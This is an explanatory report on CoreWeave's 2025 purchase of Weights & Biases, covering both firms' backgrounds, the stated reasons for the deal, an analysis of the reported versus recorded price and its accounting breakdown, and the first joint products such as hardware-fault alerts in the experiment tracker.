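# CoreWeave's 2025 acquisition of Weights & Biases: the deal, the price and the reasons

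## CoreWeave and Weights & Biases before the deal

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), bought Weights & Biases, a San Francisco company that makes software for AI developers to record, compare and evaluate their work. The deal became public on 4 March 2025 and closed on 5 May, as CoreWeave (2025) announced that day.

CoreWeave and Weights & Biases worked in different layers of what the industry calls the AI stack, the technology needed to make and run AI. Data centres and chips are at the bottom of the stack, followed by system software, developer tooling and then applications. CoreWeave's business was in the lower layers, while Weights & Biases made developer tooling, the software that developers use to build, test and monitor models and applications.

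### CoreWeave: from mining ethereum to renting out GPUs

CoreWeave began as Atlantic Crypto, which Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee set up in 2017 to mine the cryptocurrency ethereum. Intrator and Venturo came from a small hedge fund that bet on natural gas. The company earned coins by running the calculations that kept ethereum's network going. It used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and are now used to train and run most AI models. According to NBC New York, Venturo later said they chose ethereum because it needed no specialised hardware. That choice proved important because machines that can only mine have no other market. During the cryptocurrency slump of 2018 and 2019, the company bought distressed hardware and went from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands.

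Meanwhile, other firms had begun asking for access to those GPUs because they could not afford the big cloud providers' prices, Runtime reported. Atlantic Crypto renamed itself CoreWeave in December 2019 and in 2020 launched its GPU cloud, a service that rents out data-centre computers built around GPUs. Intrator told Fortune (2024) that the founders knew GPUs had other uses but had no idea AI would become so large a market.

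The growth, when it came, was extreme. These figures are from CoreWeave's *Prospectus* of 27 March 2025, the document for its share listing that month:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16 million | $229 million | $1.9 billion |
| Net loss | $31 million | $594 million | $863 million |
| Share of revenue from committed contracts | 20% | 88% | 96% |
| Share of revenue from the largest customer | 16% | 35% (Microsoft) | 62% (Microsoft) |
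| GPUs running at year end | over 17,000 | over 53,000 | over 250,000 |

Under CoreWeave's committed, or "take-or-pay", contracts, a customer reserves a number of GPUs, typically for two to five years, and pays a fixed hourly price per GPU whether or not it uses them. The customer usually pays part of the contract's total value on signing; the average across CoreWeave's active contracts was 15% to 25%. CoreWeave generally orders the GPUs at about the same time, takes about three months to install them, and then bills monthly. It expected to earn back its spending on equipment in about two and a half years. At the end of 2024 it had $15.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

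The revenue was predictable, but it depended on very few buyers. A second customer, which CoreWeave did not name, brought in another 15% of 2024 revenue, leaving 23% for everyone else (Garfinkle, 2025, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*). CoreWeave told investors that a new OpenAI contract worth up to $11.55 billion would bring Microsoft's share of future contracted revenue below half, though CoreWeave would then depend on OpenAI as well.

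CoreWeave's day-to-day business made money in 2024, with an operating income of $324 million. The company's net loss came from items deducted after operating income, such as interest and tax, which totalled nearly $1.2 billion. CoreWeave had $7.9 billion of debt at the end of the year. It bought chips with money borrowed against contracts that customers had already signed.

### A thin top layer

CoreWeave divided what it sold into three layers. Infrastructure services provided GPUs, ordinary processors, networking and storage. Managed software services provided the system software that customers needed to use thousands of machines together. The main product was CoreWeave's own version of Kubernetes, an open-source system that decides which program runs on which machine. Monitoring software ran across both layers to spot failing machines and replace them. Based on its own internal tests, CoreWeave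 claimed that its technology let customers get up to about 20% more useful work out of their chips than a comparable benchmark.

The third layer, application software services, had much less in it. CoreWeave described four items:

- SUNK, released in early 2024, which lets Slurm, the job scheduler that model developers favour for training, run inside Kubernetes, so that training jobs and finished models can share one set of machines.
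- Tensorizer, which loads a model quickly from storage into GPU memory and speeds up the saving of progress during training.
- Services for inference, the running of a finished model to produce outputs. The detailed description called these "planned".
- Weights & Biases' main product for training models, which CoreWeave did not yet own.

That left CoreWeave with two working products of its own. Both made jobs run more smoothly on a cluster, but neither helped developers evaluate the resulting model. CoreWeave did not charge separately for them. Its hourly price per GPU covered computing, networking and all the software, and only storage cost extra. Customers who wanted more could use other companies' tools, and CoreWeave had partnerships with several software firms for that purpose.

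### Weights & Biases: a tool built for OpenAI

Before Weights & Biases, Lukas Biewald and Chris Van Pelt spent a decade running CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, which supplied labelled data for training AI. Biewald felt his technical skills were getting out of date and asked OpenAI for an unpaid internship, according to Insight Partners' *How Lukas Biewald grew Weights & Biases from a side project* (2023). While working on a robotics project there, he was frustrated that he had no good way to see what his models were doing. Weights & Biases grew out of that problem, starting with a prototype that Van Pelt wrote for him. Shawn Lewis, a former Google engineer who had built tools there for making sense of hardware test data, joined soon after. The company is named after the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.

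*Chris, Shawn, and Lukas*, the founders' own account published by Weights & Biases, describes the first version as mostly a command-line tool for saving data. Van Pelt added a simple line chart of training progress, and that was all customers wanted to talk about. Lewis had assumed that data scientists would rather draw their own charts. The company responded to the customers' interest by expanding its visual features.

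Weights & Biases was founded in 2017. The company's *About us* page and CoreWeave's announcement of the purchase both give that year. In a conversation between the founders in November 2021, Biewald said he had been running the company for four and a half years, which points to the first half of 2017. Insight Partners, an investor in the company, puts the founding in 2018. That date probably comes from the public launch, which Weights & Biases (2018) announced on 31 May 2018 together with a $5 million investment.

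Weights & Biases raised $45 million in February 2021 in a round led by Insight Partners. In August 2023 it announced another $50 million, led by Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Weights & Biases, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *AI development tooling startup Weights & Biases reels in $50M* (2023) reported the same valuation, $250 million higher than in the previous round in late 2021. The company had raised more than $250 million in total by the time of the deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *IPO-bound CoreWeave to buy AI developer Weights & Biases* (2025).

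Less is known about Weights & Biases' revenue. Insight Partners wrote in September 2023 that annual recurring revenue had grown twentyfold since its investment, but gave no starting figure. The company did publish user numbers, reporting 100,000 in 2021, over 700,000 in 2023 and over a million by March 2025. CoreWeave (2025), announcing the purchase, counted over 1,400 organisations as customers, among them Nvidia, Toyota and AstraZeneca, and more than 30 builders of large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Meta and Cohere. These are the two companies' own counts, and they do not separate heavy users from light ones. OpenAI's Peter Welinder did confirm in the 2023 release that OpenAI had been the first customer and used the software to train its models.

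OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Nvidia also rented machines from CoreWeave. Nvidia had invested in both companies, and it made the GPUs in those machines.

Weights & Biases had competitors. Tan (2023), in *Weights & Biases*, listed Comet as offering something very similar, and MLflow, from the data company Databricks, as an open-source alternative with fewer features. Teams could also write their own trackers, and Weights & Biases devoted a page of its website to arguing against that.

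### Models and Weave

By 2025 Weights & Biases had two main products. One of them, W&B Models, is for people who train models or fine-tune them (train an existing model further on their own data). Its core feature is experiment tracking, which records the settings, code version, measurements and outputs of each training run so that a team can compare and repeat runs. It also includes Sweeps, a tool that searches automatically for good settings, and a registry that records which version of a model is in use and which data went into it.

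W&B Weave is for people who build applications on language models, whether or not they trained the model. It lets them follow what an application does with each request, find the step where an answer went wrong, and score the application against a set of test cases. The name can be confusing in older sources because in 2023 Tan described Weave as a toolkit for building dashboards, and the company was then selling its language-model debugging tool as W&B Prompts.

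### One model, twenty runs

For example, a software company might want a model that sorts incoming support messages by category. It could take an existing language model and fine-tune it on messages its staff have already sorted, holding back 1,000 of them for testing.

The team does not know the best settings in advance, so it tries every combination of five learning rates (how strongly each batch of examples changes the model), two batch sizes (how many examples the model sees before each change) and either two or four passes through the data, for a total of 20 runs.

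To use the tracker, an engineer adds a few lines to the training program; Tan put it at five. From then on each run sends its settings to Weights & Biases, along with the version of the dataset, measurements of the model's error as training goes on, and how busy the GPUs are. It can also save copies of the model along the way. The team ends up with one table of 20 rows. Four of them might look like this:

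| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Error on training data | Correct on test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00001 | 32 | 2 | 0.61 | 84.1% |
| 11 | 0.00005 | 32 | 2 | 0.34 | 91.2% |
| 12 | 0.00005 | 32 | 4 | 0.19 | 90.4% |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 16 | 4 | 0.05 | 86.7% |

Run 18 does worse than runs 11 and 12 on messages it has not seen, despite having by far the lowest error on the training data, so it has partly memorised its examples. Run 3 has learned too little. Runs 11 and 12 differ by eight messages out of 1,000, which is well within chance. Run 11 needed half as many passes, so the team picks it, perhaps after repeating both runs, which it can do because the tracker kept the exact settings and data version. The team then marks run 11's model in the registry as the one to use. Once the model is sorting live messages, Weave records the messages and the model's answers.

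Suppose the team did all this on CoreWeave, using eight GPUs per run, and that each run took one hour for two passes or two hours for four. The 20 runs would take 240 GPU-hours. Nvidia made the chips. CoreWeave supplied the data centre (usually leased), the network, and the system software that queued the runs and kept the machines working. Its bill depends on the GPU-hours used. Weights & Biases supplied the developer tooling, which needs very little computing power. The team supplied the application at the top of the stack.

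The team in the example doesn't have to rent its computers from CoreWeave, however. The added lines of code send the same measurements from any machine that can reach a Weights & Biases server, so the team could do ten runs on Amazon's cloud and ten on its own computers and still compare all 20 in one table. It could also run the server itself. Lewis recalled that the founders planned for this early on, because customers' training data was too valuable and too private to send elsewhere, and Van Pelt described a version that could keep its files in storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In its 2023 release, Weights & Biases named all three companies' clouds as partners. It also listed CoreWeave among the specialist providers its software already worked with, a year and a half before CoreWeave agreed to buy it.

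## March 2025: the announcement and the case for the purchase

On 3 March 2025, CoreWeave publicly filed to list its shares. It did not state how much it hoped to raise, but Garfinkle cited reports based on anonymous sources, with Reuters giving a valuation of $35 billion and Bloomberg a raise of roughly $4 billion.

The next day The Information reported that CoreWeave was in talks to buy Weights & Biases for $1.7 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, CoreWeave confirmed the purchase minutes later but did not give a price. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and CoreWeave expected it to close in the first half of the year. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks leading the share listing, also advised CoreWeave on the purchase.

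The listing was much smaller than early reports had suggested. On 27 March CoreWeave set the price at $40 a share for 37.5 million shares, or $1.5 billion. Existing shareholders were selling 910,000 of these and CoreWeave the rest. After fees, CoreWeave (2025) expected to receive about $1.4 billion, and its lenders had first claim on all of it. About $1.0 billion was to pay off a loan from 2024, and $500 million was to be held in escrow as security for a different loan. CoreWeave also gave OpenAI $350 million of shares as part of their computing contract and received no cash for those shares.

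At $40 a share, CoreWeave was worth about $18.6 billion, roughly half the figure from Reuters. The shares opened at $39 on 28 March and closed just under $40. Brady (2025), in *The CEO of CoreWeave explains why they went public*, asked Michael Intrator that day about the smaller offer. Intrator blamed poor market conditions and called going public "a means to an end". CoreWeave pays for its data centres mostly with debt, and he expected it could borrow more cheaply once listed.

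In the prospectus for the listing, CoreWeave gave three arguments for buying Weights & Biases. Each involves CoreWeave offering more software, but they rest on different assumptions, so one could be wrong even if the others were right.

### Filling out the application layer

CoreWeave had little software of its own for developers. It wrote that acquiring Weights & Biases would let it offer "an end-to-end, fully managed software platform" to people who build, fine-tune and experiment with models. Weights & Biases had spent nearly eight years building the tools CoreWeave lacked, and the purchase would also bring CoreWeave its engineers and paying customers.

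Selling tools and machines together only helps CoreWeave if customers want both from the same supplier. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that many enterprises do, because they want a "turnkey cloud platform" where they can build and run AI applications in one place, but he gave no figures. His claim is plausible for a bank or a manufacturer with a small AI team, but less so for OpenAI or Meta, which had chosen their tools and cloud providers separately and already used both CoreWeave and Weights & Biases.

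CoreWeave's customers could use Weights & Biases without CoreWeave owning it. The software had worked on CoreWeave's machines since at least 2023. In the same prospectus, CoreWeave promoted customers' freedom to bring their own storage and system software and to add other companies' tools. So a customer could already assemble most of an "end-to-end" platform. Ownership could add a single contract and a single support team, and would give CoreWeave the subscription revenue.

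That revenue was probably small by CoreWeave's standards. In November 2023 Tan gave the price of the team plan as $50 per user per month for up to ten users, so a full team paid $6,000 a year. CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, divided by the number of GPUs it was running at the end of that year, comes to about $7,600 per GPU. The figure for a GPU in use all year would be higher, since many arrived during the year. A ten-person team on that plan brought in less than one rented GPU. Large enterprises paid prices that Weights & Biases did not publish, and these may have been much higher. Still, the comparison suggests that CoreWeave stood to gain more from the computing that those developers might go on to rent.

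### A new entry point to the cloud

CoreWeave planned to use Weights & Biases as "a new entry point for customers to access our CoreWeave Cloud platform". It wrote this in a passage about winning customers beyond the AI labs, in industries such as banking, high-frequency trading and pharmaceuticals.

A company that signs one of CoreWeave's committed contracts has to negotiate, pay part of the price upfront and accept a multi-year term. An engineer at the same company can open a free personal account with Weights & Biases and start tracking experiments that afternoon, long before anyone considers leasing a cluster. If the project goes well, it needs more GPUs. By then the engineer uses Weights & Biases every day, and if the software offers CoreWeave's machines then, CoreWeave may gain a customer its sales staff would never have met.

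Some of the necessary technology already existed. Tan described a Weights & Biases feature called Launch, which let users start a job from the software and run it on outside GPUs. He also cited the precedent of Databricks, which used its rival experiment tracker, MLflow, to win new customers.

The plan can bring in much money only if the engineers who use the tracker have some say in which cloud their employer pays for, the employer is free to switch, and CoreWeave has GPUs to spare. Switching is hard for an employer whose data and spending commitments are with Amazon or Microsoft. CoreWeave also had few spare GPUs in March 2025, by its own account. Intrator told Brady that clients were waiting in line and that the company was "throttled" by how fast it could build. New demand could therefore change who rented CoreWeave's GPUs, but there were few idle ones for it to fill. It might matter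 more later, because CoreWeave planned to put some GPUs from expired contracts into a pool for on-demand rental, which would suit Weights & Biases' smaller customers.

Developers who liked Weights & Biases' tracker did not have to rent GPUs from CoreWeave. CoreWeave had promised that the software would keep working with any cloud provider, so a team that trained its models on Amazon's cloud could stay there without losing anything. SiliconANGLE expected that customers would "likely be 'encouraged'" to consider CoreWeave, but they could easily decline.

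The potential revenue is also modest next to CoreWeave's other business. Several of the largest companies on Weights & Biases' customer list already rented from CoreWeave, so new business would have to come mainly from the rest. If one in twenty of the 1,400 customers began spending $1 million a year on CoreWeave's GPUs, those 70 customers would bring in $70 million a year, less than 4% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue. In May, Intrator told shareholders about a $4 billion contract expansion with a single AI company (MarketBeat, *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Even spread over several years, that expansion would bring in far more each year than the 70 hypothetical customers.

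### Vertical integration "up the stack"

CoreWeave listed greater vertical integration, meaning ownership of several successive layers of the AI stack, as a growth strategy in its own right. It wanted more control over its data centres "down the stack" and more software "up the stack". It expected Weights & Biases to speed up the expansion of its developer tools and make it easier to keep adding more. This argument concerns what a company can do when it owns neighbouring layers instead of working with a partner, whereas the argument about the application layer was that CoreWeave lacked a product.

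One possible gain is joint engineering. Imagine that the error in a long training run suddenly stops falling. Weights & Biases' charts show the stall, while CoreWeave's monitoring software shows whether a GPU or a network link is failing. An engineer who could see both on one screen would know much sooner whether to change the settings or wait for a replacement machine. In a blog post on the deal, CoreWeave promised a combination of "real-time model performance monitoring and robust orchestration", which points in this direction. (Orchestration is the work of assigning jobs to machines.)

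Through the purchase, CoreWeave also expected to serve more enterprises directly as it expanded into higher-level software. Tens of thousands of them used its machines only indirectly, through AI products from the labs that rented them.

The joint features would have to be valuable and hard for two independent companies to build by sharing data. A feature that works only on CoreWeave's machines gives developers a reason to rent them, but it makes Weights & Biases less useful to everyone else. If the feature works on every cloud, CoreWeave gets little advantage from owning it. Selling directly to enterprises also means competing with Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer, which sells AI services to the same kinds of company.

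Owning developer tools did not lower the cost of chips, power or borrowing, which accounted for most of CoreWeave's spending and risk. The plans to move down the stack related much more directly to those costs.

### What Weights & Biases' leaders said they would gain

Neither chief executive said much about the reasons for the deal on the day it was announced. Intrator called Weights & Biases "a phenomenal platform" for organisations of any size. Lukas Biewald said in the CoreWeave press release that the goal was "rapidly accelerating adoption" among AI labs and enterprises, which suggests that he saw CoreWeave partly as a sales channel.

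In *W&B being acquired by CoreWeave*, a post dated 5 March, the leaders of Weights & Biases said they expected to build "many more useful things for our mutual customers" and saw a lot of room for innovation where hardware and software meet. They also cared about what the sale would be like for employees, and stressed that CoreWeave was "a small, fast moving organization", not a giant company. When the deal closed in May, Weights & Biases added a line promising "more resources, more support". In CoreWeave's announcement that day, Biewald said he expected the combination to speed up investment in the platform.

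Weights & Biases' leaders hoped for money, reach and closer access to the hardware, but they did not explain why the company couldn't get these while staying independent. Some pressures that Tan described in 2023 may be part of the answer. He said developers were moving from fine-tuning models on their own machines to using cloud services, and model makers were starting to offer fine-tuning themselves. OpenAI's new fine-tuning service did not work with Weights & Biases at the time. Developers can easily add a tracker to a training program they write themselves, but when the model's maker runs the training, the tracker's owner needs that company's cooperation. Owning both a tracker and a cloud would be one response to this, though none of the founders gave it as a reason.

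Biewald had previously sold another company, CrowdFlower. The show notes to his later podcast interview with Ries, *From Fired CEO to Billion-Dollar Exit*, describe the CoreWeave deal as feeling "fundamentally different" from that sale, and less stressful.

### More than a renter of GPUs?

Given the timing, CoreWeave may have bought Weights & Biases partly to impress investors. It was about to raise money from them while most of its revenue came from two customers, and owning a well-known software company with 1,400 customers would strengthen its pitch.

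Some analysts came close to this reading. Patience (2025), in *CoreWeave Files for IPO*, wrote the day after the announcement that the purchase added a software layer that "should help differentiate it from its competition". He also thought CoreWeave would probably want to rely less on Microsoft, and warned that its services might become a commodity, meaning that buyers would choose between providers mainly on price. (Patience works for the Futurum Group, which discloses that it does business with many technology companies, including ones he discussed.) Artemis Analytics' *CoreWeave* treats the purchase as part of an effort to diversify, because it brings in customers that include startups. And Bizety's *Business Model Overview* (2025), written that October after CoreWeave had bought two more software companies, OpenPipe and Monolith, puts it most directly: CoreWeave "doesn't want to be seen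 simply as a Neocloud" that rents out GPUs. (A neocloud is a newer cloud company that specialises in GPUs.)

None of them offers evidence that the listing determined when CoreWeave made the purchase. CoreWeave may have wanted both the product and a stronger pitch to investors, and its later purchases fit a lasting interest in software better than a one-off effort to make the share sale more attractive.

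If CoreWeave did hope to change how investors saw it, it had little success that month. *Quick S-1 Teardown* (Turck and Kabeer, 2025), written before the listing, described the company as a blend of "a cloud provider, a hardware company, and a startup", with heavy debt and heavy dependence on Microsoft. On the first day of trading, Jeremy Kahn wrote in Fortune (2025) that CoreWeave's "entire business" was running data centres full of Nvidia chips. A day later, in Contrary Research's *CoreWeave's Muted Debut* (2025), the investor Kyle Harrison similarly described the core of the business as buying Nvidia's GPUs and renting them out, and his article didn't mention Weights & Biases. He mainly questioned whether demand for AI computing would last, but he also pointed to how fast the GPUs lose value. CoreWeave presented its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing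 the service, as about 75%, but Harrison put it at about 30% once those costs included wear on the equipment.

Intrator also answered the question of customer concentration without citing Weights & Biases. He pointed Brady to the new OpenAI contract, which would reduce Microsoft's share. He argued that very few companies need computing on the largest scale, so any provider that serves them will depend on a handful of customers. Businesses such as JPMorgan and IBM would be "wonderful clients too", he said, but they would not be building three-gigawatt facilities. Asked what set CoreWeave apart, he named the software that runs its machines, its understanding of power markets and its ability to raise money.

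## The price: $1.7 billion reported, $1.03 billion recorded

The Information reported a price of $1.7 billion, citing unnamed sources, and the companies disclosed no terms in March 2025. CoreWeave later recorded a price of $1.029 billion in its accounts, $671 million less than the reported price. Investors had valued Weights & Biases at $1.25 billion in 2023, so the reported price is 36% above that valuation and the recorded price is 18% below it.

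### One source, many repetitions

The companies had signed a definitive agreement in February, according to the notes to the accounts in CoreWeave's prospectus, so they were already past the "talks" that The Information described. Other outlets repeated the $1.7 billion figure within a day. Cryptonewz (2025) wrote that the deal "cost CoreWeave" that amount, and credited The Information. Patience also called it a reported figure. Neither had separate evidence for the number, so the repetition doesn't make it more reliable.

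A figure of $1.4 billion also circulated. SiliconANGLE used it in a headline, but the article itself gave The Information's figure of $1.7 billion. A year later, Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2026) also gave $1.4 billion, without a breakdown. The line above it lists $1.4 billion as the net proceeds of CoreWeave's share listing, so Quartr may have confused the two. That can't explain SiliconANGLE's headline, which appeared three weeks before the listing.

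### Nine weeks to closing

The purchase was subject to "customary closing conditions, including regulatory approvals", according to *CoreWeave acquisition of Weights and Biases* by Davis Polk, CoreWeave's law firm. In the United States, companies planning a purchase this large normally have to notify the federal antitrust authorities and wait 30 days. CoreWeave warned in its March announcement that the approvals and the closing date were uncertain. The deal closed on 5 May, about nine weeks after the announcement, with CoreWeave buying all of Weights & Biases' outstanding equity.

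CoreWeave went public between signing the deal and closing it. The owners of Weights & Biases had agreed to accept shares in a private company, but by the time they received them, the shares had a market price. Under American accounting rules, a buyer that pays in shares records them at their value on the closing date, so nobody could have known the recorded price when the deal was signed in March.

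### Nine-tenths in stock

The breakdown of the payment is in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*:

| What CoreWeave paid with | Amount | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $96 million | 9.3% |
| Ordinary shares and restricted stock awards | $929 million | 90.3% |
| Replacement restricted stock units | $4 million | 0.4% |
| Total | $1,029 million | 100% |

Restricted stock awards are shares that the holder already owns but the company can buy back if the holder leaves too soon. Restricted stock units are promises to deliver shares later. The replacement units took the place of awards that staff held in Weights & Biases.

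Paying mostly in stock let CoreWeave keep its cash for data centres. It had $1.36 billion of cash at the end of 2024, and an all-cash purchase would have used about three-quarters of it. The net cash cost was less than the $96 million because CoreWeave also acquired the $51 million that Weights & Biases held in its accounts.

CoreWeave issued about 20 million shares, worth $1,013 million, for all the companies it bought in 2025, but did not give a separate share count for Weights & Biases. That purchase accounts for $933 million of the total, and so for most of the shares. The former owners of Weights & Biases received roughly 4% of CoreWeave but only about 1% of the votes, because the CoreWeave founders' shares carry ten votes each.

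CoreWeave agreed to stock-based awards worth $123 million for Weights & Biases' staff but counted only $33 million of this in the purchase price. Accountants treat stock that employees must stay to earn as pay for future work and expense it over the following years. CoreWeave expected to record $79 million this way. It did not explain the other $11 million, though it may have expensed that amount immediately. It also spent $29 million on deal costs, such as advisers' fees, and recorded this separately as an administrative expense.

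### What the money bought

After an acquisition, the buyer must divide the price among the things it bought. It estimates a fair value for each asset it can identify separately, then subtracts the liabilities it took on. Any amount it paid above that net value is goodwill. For example, if someone pays $1 million for a restaurant whose kitchen, lease and name are worth $300,000 after its debts, the goodwill is $700,000.

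For Weights & Biases, the calculation came out like this:

| Item | Amount | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | $793 million | 77.1% |
| Technology | $162 million | 15.7% |
| Cash | $51 million | 5.0% |
| Customer relationships | $36 million | 3.5% |
| Unpaid customer invoices | $13 million | 1.3% |
| Trade name | $10 million | 1.0% |
| Other assets | $4 million | 0.4% |
| Liabilities | −$40 million | −3.9% |
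| Total | $1,029 million | 100% |

CoreWeave attributed the goodwill, which was 77% of the price, mainly to the workforce and to the benefits it expected from combining the two companies' technology. A company can't list its employees as an asset, so buying a software firm nearly always produces a lot of goodwill. The share was even higher, about 83%, for the other companies CoreWeave bought that year. The 77% is therefore not a sign that CoreWeave overpaid, but it does mean that most of the price depended on people staying and on joint products that did not yet exist.

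The low value for customer relationships is more surprising, because it seems to fit badly with the idea that CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases to reach its customers. The $36 million works out to about $26,000 for each of the 1,400 customers, for relationships that CoreWeave expected to last 12 years. But this item normally covers the income a business can expect from its existing customers for what it already sells. Any hope of renting GPUs to them would fall under goodwill, so we can't tell from the accounts whether that hope was realistic.

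CoreWeave will amortize the technology over five to seven years and the trade name over five. Including the customer relationships, the expense will be roughly $30 million to $40 million a year. Goodwill stays on the books at its original value unless the company writes it down for a loss in value, which CoreWeave did not do in 2025.

### Could the share price explain the gap?

Nine-tenths of the price was in stock, so the value of CoreWeave's shares is the obvious possible explanation for the gap between the two figures. In the notes to its accounts dated 3 March, CoreWeave expected to pay primarily with about 20.4 million shares. After setting the listing price at $40, it put the number at 21,874,544 "based on" that price. The number of shares evidently depended partly on their value, but CoreWeave did not publish the formula.

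Cash and replacement units made up $100 million of the final price. For the total to reach $1.7 billion, the 20.4 million shares would have had to be worth about $78 each. The table compares that figure with several possible values for a CoreWeave share in early 2025. The last two rows use the $35 billion valuation that Reuters reported CoreWeave was seeking.

| Value of one share | Basis | Number of shares | Value of the shares | Total, with the other $100 million |
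|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Listing price, March 2025 | 21.9 million | $875 million | $975 million |
| $48 | CoreWeave's own estimate for the end of 2024 | 20.4 million | $979 million | $1,079 million |
| $75 | $35 billion divided by the 464 million shares after the listing | 20.4 million | $1,538 million | $1,638 million |
| $84 | $35 billion divided by the 419 million shares before the listing | 20.4 million | $1,705 million | $1,805 million |

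By CoreWeave's own estimate of its share value, the deal was worth about $1.1 billion at signing, close to the recorded $1.03 billion. Ordinary movement in the share price would therefore explain very little of the gap between the reported and recorded prices. The shares also did not fall between the listing and the closing. CoreWeave recorded $929 million of stock for Weights & Biases and issued at most about 20.5 million shares for all its acquisitions, so it must have valued each share at $45 or more.

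The valuation CoreWeave hoped for is a much better candidate explanation for the gap. If The Information's sources priced the stock as though CoreWeave would list at $35 billion, they would have got about $1.7 billion. Wang reported in *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave downsizes US IPO* that CoreWeave later set its price "well below even the lower end of the indicated range".

There is no direct evidence that the sources did this. If staff options, warrants and unvested stock are also counted, CoreWeave had about 501 million shares before the listing. At a $35 billion valuation, the 20.4 million shares are then worth $1.4 billion, the other reported figure. Because the method can produce either number, it is weak evidence for both. The totals in the last two rows could also be too high if a higher share price meant that the sellers received fewer shares.

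The recorded price also reflects the value of what the sellers received at only one moment. CoreWeave calculated that outside investors' shares were worth $39.6 billion on 30 June 2025. Dividing that by all 502 million shares in existence at the end of the year gives $79 a share, which is below the true price because insiders owned many of those shares. At $79, the stock that went to Weights & Biases' owners was worth around $1.4 billion, less than two months after closing. Sellers who kept their shares may well have ended up with more than the reported price, though The Information could not have known that in March.

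### Staff awards and other candidates

News reports of a purchase price sometimes include stock meant to keep employees from leaving. CoreWeave left $90 million of the staff awards out of the recorded price. Adding them brings the total to $1,119 million, which closes only 13% of the gap to the reported $1.7 billion. Adding the $29 million of deal costs, which people don't usually count as part of the price, brings the total to only $1,148 million.

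Even valuing the shares at $48 and adding the awards that CoreWeave left out gives only about $1.17 billion, more than $500 million below the reported $1.7 billion.

Debts that CoreWeave took over can't explain much of the difference between the two prices, because Weights & Biases had only $40 million of liabilities, none of them loans. A further payment that depends on later results probably doesn't explain it either, because CoreWeave listed none for this purchase.

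CoreWeave does not explain the difference in its filings, and had no particular reason to, since it never confirmed the $1.7 billion figure. The Information's sources may have used an optimistic share price, which fits the numbers best, or they may have described terms that later changed or been wrong. The recorded price is the better figure for what CoreWeave paid because it comes from audited accounts and has a full breakdown.

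### A billion dollars for an "immaterial" business

CoreWeave wrote that Weights & Biases' results since the purchase "are not material" to its own. In accounting, information is material if it could reasonably affect an investor's decisions. CoreWeave also left out the usual estimate of what the companies' combined results would have been if the purchase had happened earlier, saying that Weights & Biases' past results would not have been material either.

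Weights & Biases could have been immaterial to CoreWeave's results without being a tiny company. CoreWeave's revenue was $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. Accountants have no fixed threshold for materiality, but 5% is a common rule of thumb. By that measure, a business with $90 million of annual revenue could have been immaterial even in 2024.

Two items from the day of closing give a rough idea of Weights & Biases' size. One is $25 million of deferred revenue, which is subscription service that customers had paid for or owed payment on but had not yet received. CoreWeave classed all of it as current, meaning it expected to deliver the service within a year, so Weights & Biases could expect at least $25 million of revenue over the following 12 months. If every customer paid annually in advance and renewal dates were spread evenly through the year, about half a year's revenue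 would be deferred at any time, which suggests roughly $50 million a year. Customers who pay monthly add almost nothing to deferred revenue, so the true figure could be much higher.

The other item is the $13 million of unpaid invoices. If customers typically take two months to pay, the balance represents two months of billing, which works out to $78 million a year. But a few large annual invoices sent in April could produce the same balance. The two items also overlap, because an unpaid invoice for next year's subscription can appear in both.

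All of this is consistent with annual revenue of $50 million to $100 million, although neither company has published a figure. In that case, CoreWeave would have paid 10 to 20 times annual revenue, after subtracting the cash it acquired. Neither item indicates whether Weights & Biases made a profit.

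## After closing: products, customers and independence, May 2025 to December 2026

Weights & Biases was so small next to CoreWeave that CoreWeave called the smaller company's results immaterial. To pay off, the purchase would have to make CoreWeave's cloud more attractive or bring it new customers. CoreWeave began integrating the two companies' products soon after the deal closed on 5 May 2025.

### The first joint products

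By mid-2025 CoreWeave had added features for cluster health monitoring, real-time inference access and online evaluations, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Q2 Capex Hits Record $2.9B as AI Data Center Buildout Accelerates*.

Cluster health monitoring let users of the experiment tracker, W&B Models, see alerts from Mission Control, the system that monitors CoreWeave's machines. W&B Inference let developers send requests to open models (models whose weights anyone can download) running on CoreWeave's GPUs. W&B Weave, the product for application builders, gained online evaluations, which score an application's answers while people are using it.

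W&B Inference came closest to the "entry point" CoreWeave had described to investors, because it let developers buy a few cents' worth of CoreWeave's computing through Weights & Biases without signing a lease. The health alerts, which served customers who already rented whole clusters, are the best test of whether owning both the infrastructure and the software makes a better product.

### How a hardware fault reaches the researcher

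A team might train a model on 64 of CoreWeave's machines, each with eight GPUs. Each GPU works on its own share of the examples. The GPUs then combine their results and update the model before any can continue, so all 512 run only as fast as the slowest.

If one GPU in a 512-GPU training run overheats and stops responding, the other 511 sit idle until the training program times out. On the researcher's screen, the line showing the model's error ends, which a bug in the code or a network failure could also cause.

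Meanwhile, Mission Control detects the fault and replaces the machine with a healthy one. Since the 2025 integration, it also sends an alert to W&B Models, which has to match the failed machine to the run that was using it. The researcher sees the alert alongside the chart and knows not to change the code or settings. The job can then restart from its last saved copy. If that copy was saved at 2:00, the team repeats ten minutes of work, or about 85 GPU-hours.

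The alert can't recover those ten minutes, but it can shorten the search for the cause. If someone has to restart the job by hand, each hour spent looking for a nonexistent bug leaves 512 GPUs idle, and under a take-or-pay contract the team still pays for them. CoreWeave told investors in its *CRWV Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the feature gave researchers "immediate feedback". How much time it saves will depend on how often machines fail and how good the team already is at diagnosing failures.

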